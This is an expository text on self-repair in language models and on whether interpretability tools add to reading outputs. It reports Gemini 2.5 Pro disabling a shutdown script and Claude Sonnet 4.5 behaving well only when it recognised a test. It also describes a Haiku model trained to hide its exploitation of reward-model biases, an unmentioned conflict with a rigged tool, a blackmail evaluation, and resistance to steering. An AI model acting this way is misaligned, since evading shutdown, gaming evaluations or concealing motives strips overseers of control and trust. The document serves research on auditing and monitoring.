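
Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees and an open window lowers the temperature to 12. If the room later warms to 18, the deviation has shrunk from 8 degrees to 2, and the recovery is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A value of 1 means full recovery, 0 means none, and a negative value means the deviation grew.

Whether a model recovers from an ablation depends on the measurement. Its output may return almost to normal while the ablated component stays at zero. That is good enough for someone who only uses the model, but a probe that reads the ablated component still gets no information from it.

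The number also doesn't show what caused the recovery, and at least four things can cause it in a language model. Transformers rescale their activations to a standard size, which can automatically offset part of a disturbance. Other parts of the network may be able to replace the damaged part's function. The model may correct itself because it can process its mistake in the text it has already written. Or something inside the model may monitor the activations and counteract the disturbance, which of the four would be most like a thermostat.

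### When a part is missing

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-weight language model while it completed factual statements, replacing each layer's output with its output for a different prompt. The answer's score usually fell by less than the layer's own contribution to it, even though the ablation could also have disrupted later layers that depended on that output. A later attention layer contributed more, and some late neurons that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these changes together made up for about 70% of its lost contribution.

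Google DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to cope without them. Dropout therefore can't explain the recovery. The researchers suggest that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would have a similar effect, but they call this conjecture.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and measured how much later parts of the model compensated. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. Later parts have made up the other 0.3, so the recovery is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and very uneven. Ablating the same head could lower the score by the head's full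 direct contribution at one token and improve the prediction at another.

Part of the repair came from normalization. Before the unembedding, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for slightly more. If the correct token's score was 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and the rest grows by 2%:

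new score = (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69

The score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, a recovery of 38% of the expected drop, although no part of the network has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure only as a sign that normalization matters substantially.

Another part came from neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's net effect is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3. Anyone who expected it to fall by 1 will see a recovery of 0.7.

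Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair works this way. They asked four open models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting these neurons' signal, they varied it. A dose of +1 left a neuron at its normal value, −1 gave it the value it had for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 was halfway between. They then measured how much later components contributed to the verdict at each dose:

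contribution = *a* + *g* × dose

With *a* = −0.5 and *g* = −1.5, for example, a component contributes −2 at the normal dose, −0.5 at the midpoint and +1 at full reversal, so it works against the correct verdict in the undisturbed model and supports it when the main signal is fully reversed. A backup component's contribution would instead stay flat until the signal dropped far enough, and then rise.

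The straight line fitted well. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at two other doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights like the one in the example, but that proportion may not be typical because the researchers had selected components with an obvious connection to words like "true" and "false". Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This is consistent with the earlier 30%, because the two figures are shares of different things, and swapping in an opposite value doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

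Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the passive release of a connection that was already there. That seems right about the mechanism, but passivity doesn't by itself rule out self-restoration, since a spring passively closes a door after someone opens it. More importantly, the spring returns the door to its original position, whereas the released connection preserves the output without restoring the disturbed neuron.

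### Spare parts

Redundancy has the same limitation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the task in which GPT-2 small must work out that John gave the drink to Mary. The model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John" by 2.57. Ablating the three heads that mainly copy the name to the output reduces this margin only to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their contribution. When the researchers also held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The backups' share of the recovery is therefore:

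loss with the backups free to respond: 2.57 − 2.29 = 0.28

loss with the backups held fixed: 0.28 + 0.57 = 0.85

recovery: 1 − 0.28/0.85 ≈ 0.67

About 80% of the growth in the backups' importance remained when the researchers also froze normalization, so rescaling can't explain most of it. It is less clear whether "backup" is the right word. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten of the heads in this task, and all seven that followed their straight line were counterweights.

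The backup heads help the network keep working, but nothing repairs the three ablated heads, so the network has to run without them on every later forward pass. It also has less redundancy left. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The amount of redundancy can change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one head increased steadily during fine-tuning on this task, then changed abruptly, possibly because more backup heads had developed.

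Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation for why networks might have spare capacity. Each layer may improve on a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads could then be able to do the same job, with the earliest one normally doing it. If someone ablates that head, the job is left for the next capable head. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how the network usually works. This explanation fits some heads better than others, since certain basic heads don't seem to have substitutes.

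Inputs can be redundant too. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers on undamaged number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then tested them on sequences with some numbers deleted or replaced. The models could often still predict the next number. In the early layers, the damaged positions had the most influence on the answer, but deeper in the network the influence moved to the undamaged positions and finally to the position making the prediction. Activations at that final position that pointed in nearly the same direction as in the undamaged run were a good predictor of a correct answer. Some of the internal state seems to return, but only because the rest of the sequence still contains enough information to determine it.

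Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant when researchers ablate it to test whether the network relies on it.

### Small pushes and large ones

Networks can also absorb disturbances that don't remove any part. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very". They replaced the activation after the first layer with a blend of the two prompts' activations, then gradually shifted the blend from the first prompt toward the second. The output barely moved at first, then jumped to near the second prompt's output and stayed there. If a blend 20% of the way across moves the output only 2% of the way, the recovery is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Near the jump, a slightly larger disturbance can switch the output.

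In untrained networks, the output changed almost evenly throughout, so training must produce the flat regions. The boundaries between regions became sharper with more training and in larger models. Similar prompts showed no jump in output, probably because they lay in the same region. The same pattern appeared in several other model families, though not in Gemma.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found flat regions in six models, including a newer Gemma. In these regions, rotating an early activation slightly toward a chosen direction had almost no effect near the end of the network. The rotation kept the activation's length fixed, so a simple change of scale can't explain the result.

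They also asked whether the network absorbs disturbances in some directions better than in others. One theoretical reason to expect this is that when features are in superposition, active features cause faint false signals in others, which the network would need to suppress while still responding to real features. It should therefore resist a disturbance along a mixture of two feature directions more than one along either direction alone.

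To test this, the researchers measured how hard they had to push along single directions, such as one for wealth and one for gender, and along mixtures of the two. They summarized the results with an exponent, *p*. If each direction alone breaks through at a push of size 1, an even mixture breaks through at:

size = 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*)

With *p* = 2, the mixture also crosses the threshold at a push of 1, so the network doesn't treat either direction differently from the mixture. If each direction had a completely independent threshold, the mixture would need a push of about 1.41. Directions built from contrasting prompts had an average *p* of 2.42, which means the mixture needs a push of about 1.06, while random directions averaged close to 2. The network therefore seems to treat real concepts differently, but their mixture needs only about 6% more push.

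Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that this may not be error correction. Networks might instead learn general robustness, or later layers might return unusual activations to their normal range. Early attempts to find features by searching for a high *p* produced directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

Whatever causes the flat regions, they come closer to self-restoration than spare heads do, because later activations return to nearly their undisturbed values. A weak steering experiment that has no effect is therefore poor evidence that a direction is unimportant, since the push may have been too small to move the activations out of the flat region.

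### Resisting a steering vector

The disturbances described so far each lasted one forward pass. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models at every token of a response. They gave five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families 38 requests to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering each model toward an unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A separate language model scored the responses and counted a new attempt only when the text openly started again, with words like "wait, that's not right".

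In one case, the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B toward body positions while it explained probability. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation. The score rose from 0 to 75. Unsteered responses scored about 91, so the recovery was:

1 − (91 − 75) / (91 − 0) ≈ 0.82

The second attempt still contained an irrelevant law of optics, presumably because the steering had never stopped.

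Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in only 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials and improved it in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved their answers in fewer than 1% of trials. No model restarted in any of 7,892 trials without steering, so the restarts weren't just a habit. Steering toward the topics of random Wikipedia articles, without a sparse autoencoder, gave a similar rate of 3.6%. The restarts occurred only within a narrow range of steering strengths. Weaker steering had little effect, and stronger steering reduced the output to repetition or nonsense.

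Llama-3.3-70B was the largest model, but it also differed from the others in its training and design, so this doesn't show that size was responsible. The count also excludes models that returned to the topic without announcing it. The researchers tried a broader scoring method to capture these cases, but it gave much higher scores than a human rater did, and they didn't rely on it.

### What triggers the restart

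The text itself could cause a restart, because a model that has just written about body positions can detect from that text that it is off topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving the unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of a steered response to continue, a method called prefilling.

| Condition | Responses that restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
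| Off-topic text supplied, steering off | 7.0–13.5% | About 95% |
| Steering on throughout, same prompts | 2–3% | About 50% |

Visible text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, without monitoring of the activations. The steered rate is lower than the overall 7.4% because the researchers needed responses that had stayed off topic for a long time, which excluded early restarts. Steering also made the corrections less successful, so it seems to interfere with the repair as well as the original answer.

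Recent on-topic text might be enough to keep the model on topic after a restart, even with the steering still on. To test this, the researchers compared the text after the restart in 447 cases of recovery with two other steered continuations. A simpler judge scored these texts, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Steered text that was scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| A response with no text supplied | 8.7 |
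| A continuation of ordinary on-topic text, matched in length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text explains about half of the improvement over the lowest score. The rest could come from internal monitoring, but the explicit correction might also give the model better guidance than ordinary text does. In addition, the study defined its 447 cases as ones in which the answer improved, but did not select the comparison texts for success. Including failed restarts might therefore shrink the remaining gap.

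The best evidence for an internal contribution comes from ablation. The researchers found 26 dictionary items whose activity differed between responses paired with the right prompt and those paired with the wrong one. Removing all 26 reduced restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5% of trials. Removing random items with similar activity didn't reduce successful recoveries. On 20 new prompts, removing the chosen items cut successful recoveries by 30–45%.

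It isn't clear that these items act as a monitor. About half were more active when the response was on topic, and removing either half reduced recovery. They might help the model judge relevance or produce the wording of a correction. Their activity began to change before the restart appeared in the text, but by then the model had already written plenty of off-topic text that they could have been responding to.

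Restarts are easy to encourage. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and its rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction.

Fine-tuning had a similarly limited effect. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples in which a response goes off topic, acknowledges the mistake and then answers properly. The trained model restarted its answers more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer didn't rise. The researchers tested only one training method, and it didn't include steering during training, which might have taught the model to counteract steering.

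More effective resistance could protect a model from someone who tampers with its activations, but it could also weaken steering by a safety team. The study didn't test safety-related directions, such as honesty.

### Character over a conversation

A similar question arises for an assistant's character, which has to last through a whole conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's default character to a direction in activation space and describes the model's position along it as "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting can push the model away from the Assistant end, and the model can also drift away during some natural conversations.

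Drift alone doesn't rule out self-restoration, since a room with a thermostat also cools when someone opens a window. To show self-restoration, the character would need to return once the pressure stopped. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, in which readings moved partway back, but a user prompted that return by asking the model to review its claims about chakras.

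Pressure in a conversation is also hard to stop, because the earlier messages that pushed the character away from its default stay in the model's input unless someone deletes them. Opening a new conversation restores the default character completely, but only because the weights, where its organization is stored, never changed.

### Training as maintenance

When the weights do change, a model can return to its earlier behavior. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Jiaming Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models toward a desired behavior, then trained them further on data that opposed that behavior. The models lost the new behavior quickly at first, then much more slowly as they approached the behavior they had learned in pretraining. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

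The paper's explanation is that pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning, so further training disturbs the model's fit to the smaller dataset far more than its fit to the larger one. The paper compares this to two connected springs, where a pull stretches the weaker spring more.

A fine-tuned model's return to its pretrained behavior counts as recovery only if that behavior is the normal state and fine-tuning is the disturbance. A developer who fine-tuned the model to be safe would consider the safe behavior normal and its loss the disturbance. The model also reverts only if someone trains it further, so this tendency can't restore anything in a deployed model.

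Training does more generally maintain a network's organization, and weight decay makes this easy to see. In a common form of training, each step changes a weight *w* by:

new *w* = *w* − (learning rate × decay × *w*) + (learning rate × push)

The push comes from the training data and points in whatever direction reduces the error. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.00003 of the weight. A weight with no push behind it halves in:

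ln 2 / 0.00003 ≈ 23,000 steps

Training runs usually lower the learning rate over time, which makes the fading slower.

Under a constant push, the weight settles at push/decay, where the two balance. With a push of 0.05 and a decay of 0.1, that is 0.5. If someone changes the weight to 0.9, the deviation is 0.4 at first, 0.2 after 23,000 steps and 0.1 after 46,000, so the recovery is 50% and then 75%. In real training the push isn't constant. A wrong weight usually increases the error, which changes the push, so the weight may recover much faster than through decay alone.

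A network's organization therefore decays and is renewed during training, but the optimizer does the renewing, so this isn't self-production. Deployment stops both the decay and the renewal. If someone alters a frozen weight, its recovery stays at 0 however long the model runs. Fine-tuning restarts decay and renewal, but usually too briefly for the decay to matter. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, with the same decay, shrink an unsupported weight by only 0.1%. The much larger changes that researchers see after fine-tuning must come almost entirely from the new data's gradients, so structure that the new data don't use could survive a short run unless those gradients happen to disturb it.

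### Patterns that regrow

Frozen weights don't prevent a system from restoring its state while it runs. The clearest example is the neural cellular automaton that Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues described in 2020. It is a grid of cells, each holding 16 numbers, four of which determine the cell's color and opacity. Every cell uses the same small neural network to update its numbers based on their current values and those of its neighbors. The researchers trained this network to grow a single cell into a picture, such as a lizard.

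The first automata were trained only to grow a picture. When the researchers ran them for longer than in training, some pictures decayed and others kept growing. The researchers then added finished pictures to the starting points for training, so that the network also learned to keep them stable. Some of these automata could partly repair damage, but others grew out of control when cut. The automata regrew reliably once the researchers also trained the network to restore pictures with parts erased.

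The cells regrow the lizard's tail if it is cut away, but the rule they follow is stored in the network's weights, and nothing restores those if they are changed. Language models also have frozen weights, but ordinary training doesn't damage their activations and penalize them for failing to recover. When Garg and Beck fine-tuned their small number-sequence model on moderately damaged inputs, the damage level at which it still got half its answers right rose from 40% to 90%. This suggests that training with damage can also help transformers, at least when the damage is in the input.

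A probe fitted to the cells' hidden numbers before the damage might fail even after the picture regrows. The training objective covered only the four visible numbers in each cell and set no target for the twelve hidden ones, so a regrown lizard could look exactly like the original while its hidden numbers settle at different values.

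## Whether internal readings add to what outputs show

A reading of a model's internals can be valid, last for years and survive disturbance, and still be a waste of effort if the model's text already shows the same thing. A safety team therefore has to ask whether looking inside a network is any better than carefully reading its output.

A reading adds value if it helps someone predict or diagnose a model's behavior better than a careful reader of the outputs could. Suppose a model covers up 100 forbidden actions. A reviewer who sees only its text catches 80 of them, and a probe catches 70. The probe looks worse, but its value depends on which ones it catches:

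68 of the probe's 70 are also among the reviewer's 80: 80 + 2 = 82 caught together

50 of the probe's 70 are also among the reviewer's 80: 80 + 20 = 100 caught together

An accurate probe can also add nothing to what a model's outputs show. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, describes a hypothetical lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on strategic deception.

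A state is causally relevant if changing it changes the behavior. This is separate from whether reading the state adds to what the outputs show. When Claude continued a Spanish passage, the reading "Spanish" was correct, but swapping that state for "French" had no effect on the text. An intermediate result can determine the answer to a math problem, but if it also appears in the model's written working, reading it from the activations adds nothing.

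### Turning activations into prose

The Jacobian lens produces a list of single words, while natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic's researchers introduced in May 2026, produce a few short paragraphs. The main obstacle, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, is that nobody can check a description of an activation directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. A second model therefore rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and the description counts as good if the result is close to the original.

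Both models start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's vector, and it writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It processes the description and outputs a vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between this vector and the original activation h:

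error = average of |h − rebuilt h|²

score = 1 − error / (average of |h − average activation|²)

If activations typically lie at a squared distance of 10 from their average, and the rebuilt activations typically lie at a squared distance of 3 from the originals, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Always guessing the average would score 0.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if the reconstructor used it to rebuild the activation closely. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries of the text that preceded each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries when asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This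 training gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Why a good rebuild doesn't make a description true

This training doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score went up. The two models could also develop a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

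False claims are a more persistent problem, and their rate stayed roughly flat as training continued. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage never mentioned. A mistake like this can still help the reconstructor because it points to roughly the right subject. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims hurt the reconstruction most, false but relevant ones less, and unrelated ones least, though the pattern was noisy.

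Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighboring tokens was more likely to be true. These rules of thumb come from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. It is much harder to establish whether they also hold for claims about what the model is doing with the input.

A description can also score highly while omitting something important. The J-space holds at most about 10% of the variance in Claude's activations but matters most in multi-step reasoning, so a description that scores 0.9 could, in the worst case, leave it out entirely. The verbalizer might also add things that the activation doesn't contain, because it is a complete language model and can infer them. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this.

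The researchers tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew some of the information an activation should encode. Results improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though the score on one classification test rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a language model that saw the full input would probably do well in all five settings, so the tests show that the descriptions contain real information but not that they add any.

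### Diagnosing Claude Opus 4.6

The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such conversations, each in a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

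This persistence made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, with the prompt translated into English but the response left in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them. The outputs showed only that the language changed, while the descriptions suggested that the model had been treating the user as a native speaker of that language all along. A good engineer might have suspected the data anyway, but nobody repeated the investigation without the NLA.

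In another case, the model seemed dishonest. It had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and it reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. They checked part of this separately by tracing how features from a sparse autoencoder contributed to the output. This also indicated that the model had calculated the answer in advance and relied on it more than on the tool's result.

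The researchers can also test a description by editing it. They rebuild one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then steer the model along the difference. Opus 4.6 normally rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit", and the descriptions mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line, before the model had written the second. Changing the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description changed the rhyme about half the time. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely.

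A second experiment avoids this weakness. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, left its numbers unchanged, and steered the model at a single token of the prompt. The model then chose odd numbers more often than when it was steered in a random direction. This is decent evidence of causal relevance, although small changes to the prompt also altered the model's choice, and the behavior didn't seem to recur in the public version of the model.

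### Unspoken recognition of a test

Internal readings may be most useful for showing whether a model treats a situation as a test. If it does, its good behavior is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if the description for any of them referred to an evaluation. They also recorded whether the response itself mentioned being tested.

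In ordinary coding sessions, the NLA flagged 2 of 50 responses (4%), and both came from conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. A careful reader of the prompts could often have guessed that they came from a test, but couldn't have told whether the model had registered this. The NLA's descriptions offer some evidence about that.

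The verbalizer may also have supplied the conclusion that the question was a test, with the model having encoded only the format of an exam question. The researchers therefore tried to change how likely the model was to regard the situation as a test. Steering toward or away from evaluation awareness moved the flagged rate in the expected direction on all six evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven they rewrote, though several differences were small enough to be noise. They consider the rate suitable for comparing tests, but not for estimating how strongly the model suspects that it is being tested.

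In one evaluation, which gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the model mentioned the possibility of a test in its output more often than the NLA detected it. The remark took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss it. But even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test.

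*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports similar findings from the Jacobian lens. During safety tests, "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" appeared in the readings even when the outputs didn't express them. "Fake" and "fictional" also sometimes appeared when the model was being tested. When search results contained a prompt injection (text planted to hijack the model), the lens showed that the model had detected it. The readings of a model trained to write malicious code included "secretly" and "trick".

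The readings from the malicious model are encouraging, but the researchers already knew what was wrong with it. In an ordinary audit, "manipulation" could mean that the model is planning to manipulate someone or that it has noticed manipulation in the text, and the list of words doesn't show which. Ablation helps more because it shows whether the behavior depends on the internal state. For example, removing the internal signs of being in a test exposed hidden malicious behavior.

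Anthropic had already done something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model misbehaved 0% of the time in the company's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, the misbehavior rate rose to roughly 8%. Someone who had only counted bad outputs in the original tests would have concluded that the model was safe.

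This result meets both standards, provided that the change came from suppressing evaluation awareness and not from disturbing the model in general. Strong enough steering in any direction can impair a model's judgment, which may make it misbehave more. Comparing the result with steering of the same strength in random directions can help separate the two explanations. DeepMind's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work. The 8% also isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in normal use, since the steering only partly suppressed evaluation awareness.

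### An audit with a known answer

Diagnoses of real models are hard to grade because nobody knows the full truth about the models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide this.

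An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out what was wrong with a model. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model had learned about the biases it was exploiting, and not just notice odd behavior such as chocolate in an omelette. The researchers varied which tools the agent had.

| What the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
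|---|---|---|
| No training data | It could find the hidden motive | No reliable improvement |
| All the training data | It succeeded more often | No reliable improvement |
| Only the pretraining data, which contained the fictitious study | No benefit, because searching already worked well | No reliable improvement |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to something, read the NLA's descriptions along the response, and found the habit labeled as a known bias of reward models. The NLA had not been trained on the documents about the study. This is probably the best evidence that an internal reading can supply a diagnosis that is hard to get by talking to a model.

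The last row weakens the case somewhat. When the agent had only the pretraining data, it searched for "reward model" and found the fictitious study almost immediately. With all the data it did worse, because it seemed to assume that the problem had started in later training and looked mainly there. Plain text was enough for an agent that searched in the right place. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agent found, and mainly helped by connecting them to a common cause.

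Two features of the set-up also favored the NLA. First, the researchers read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. In a new audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to choose. Second, the researchers added a clause to the grading rules crediting evidence from a model's internals, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. This change seems reasonable, but the success rates therefore depend partly on what counts as an answer.

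It is also somewhat unclear what the agent was reading. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictitious study. An activation about chocolate might have triggered that knowledge even if the activation didn't encode the study. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what the model was using at that moment, though little to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned.

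### When reading the text is enough

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* was much more pessimistic about existing tools. DeepMind's team wrote that most of them struggle with the behaviors that now matter, which involve large models, complicated environments, long chains of thought and agents that take many actions. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and decided to give them lower priority. It had expected classifiers built on their features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, sparse autoencoders also failed to beat a steering direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The team still considers them useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

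*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest method first and gives an example in which this was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems on a computer that would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the instruction "please let us shut you down". The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, though its behavior had looked like self-preservation. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

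This explanation passed a causal test without anyone looking at an activation. This isn't quite a direct comparison of methods, because the researchers stopped once reading the text had worked and never tried the more demanding ones. The approach also depended on the confusion showing in the chain of thought. It may work less often with newer models, which can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

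The team's assessment is now a year old, and both NLAs and the Jacobian lens came later. NLAs work on frontier models and have helped with real audits, but they do little to solve the problem of length. At about 500 tokens of description for each activation, covering a transcript of 10,000 tokens would require:

10,000 × 500 = 5,000,000 tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical, and agents often produce longer transcripts. An auditor therefore has to choose where to look, and the blackmail test shows how easily a sample can miss something that appears openly in the model's output. Probes take little enough compute to run at every token, but they can detect only what someone has already thought to look for. The auditor could sensibly use the text and some probes to pick out suspicious passages, then run the NLA only on those.

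### Asking the model

A model's plausible answer about what is going on inside it proves little, because a model that has learned from human writing can describe thoughts convincingly whether or not it has any access to its own states. Lindsey found a way to check some of these answers. The researcher adds the activation pattern for a known concept to the network, as in steering, and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. Because the researcher chose the concept, they can compare the model's answer with it.

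*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that models could sometimes notice an injected concept and name it. Some could also recall what they had intended to write and use that to distinguish their own text from text someone else had inserted in their reply. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) points out that introspection is disputed even in people, and some researchers regard it as an elaborate illusion.

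The simplest alternative explanation is that the injection disturbs the model and makes it more inclined to answer "yes" to anything. *Introspection or Entropy* tests this on open models by asking unrelated factual questions during the injection. Suppose that the model's score for "yes" is normally 4 below its score for "no", and that the injection narrows the gap to 2:

chance of "yes" before: 1/(1 + e⁴) ≈ 2%

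chance of "yes" after: 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 12%

The apparent sixfold increase in detecting thoughts can count as evidence of introspection only as far as it is specific to questions about the model's own states. If the gap narrows by the same amount when the model is asked whether a triangle has four sides, none of the increase reflects introspection.

A general inclination to say "yes" can't explain how a model names the right concept, but the injection might, because steering a model toward bread makes it more likely to write "bread" whatever the question. *Introspection or Entropy* argues that introspection requires the model to represent its own state through an internal route. Someone who discovers that they are angry by looking in a mirror has learned something true, but not by introspection. The paper concludes that current open models don't represent their own states in this way.

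Claude's reports of planted concepts depend on the few attention heads that contribute most to copying J-space content, which is some evidence of an internal route. This doesn't show that the model recognizes the concept as part of its own state, because it may need the same heads to use the concept for anything else.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of these experiments and repeats several of them on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. A model's idea of itself as an AI can also lead it to deny having mental states, so even a "no" is hard to interpret. The models most likely to be capable of introspection are ones that outsiders can't test directly. Since similar effects in open models have more ordinary explanations, Shiller thinks it is up to researchers with access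 to those models to show that they are different.

Even if a model introspects well, its self-reports might not be a good substitute for an outside reading of its activations. If someone asks afterward whether a conversation was a test, the model can reread the transcript and notice clues that it had not put together at the time. It may also lie, and safety teams most need a trustworthy report when a model is deceptive. An NLA's verbalizer receives only one activation, and training rewards it for descriptions from which that activation can be accurately reconstructed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it might therefore describe the activation honestly even if the original model would not.

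That advantage has limits. A model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior trained into it, and an NLA might miss this information just as the model's own report would. Training a model against any reader can also make that reader's results unreliable.

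## What would make lasting, readable organization more likely

Developers can influence the organization that training produces through their choice of the network's design, its training data and the error that training reduces. Researchers have changed all three to get structure that is easier to read or lasts longer. Open-ended search and looped designs are two candidates already discussed. So far this is mostly trial and error. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory describing hidden representations is emerging, but there is no standard method yet for building a readable network.

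### Removing most of the connections

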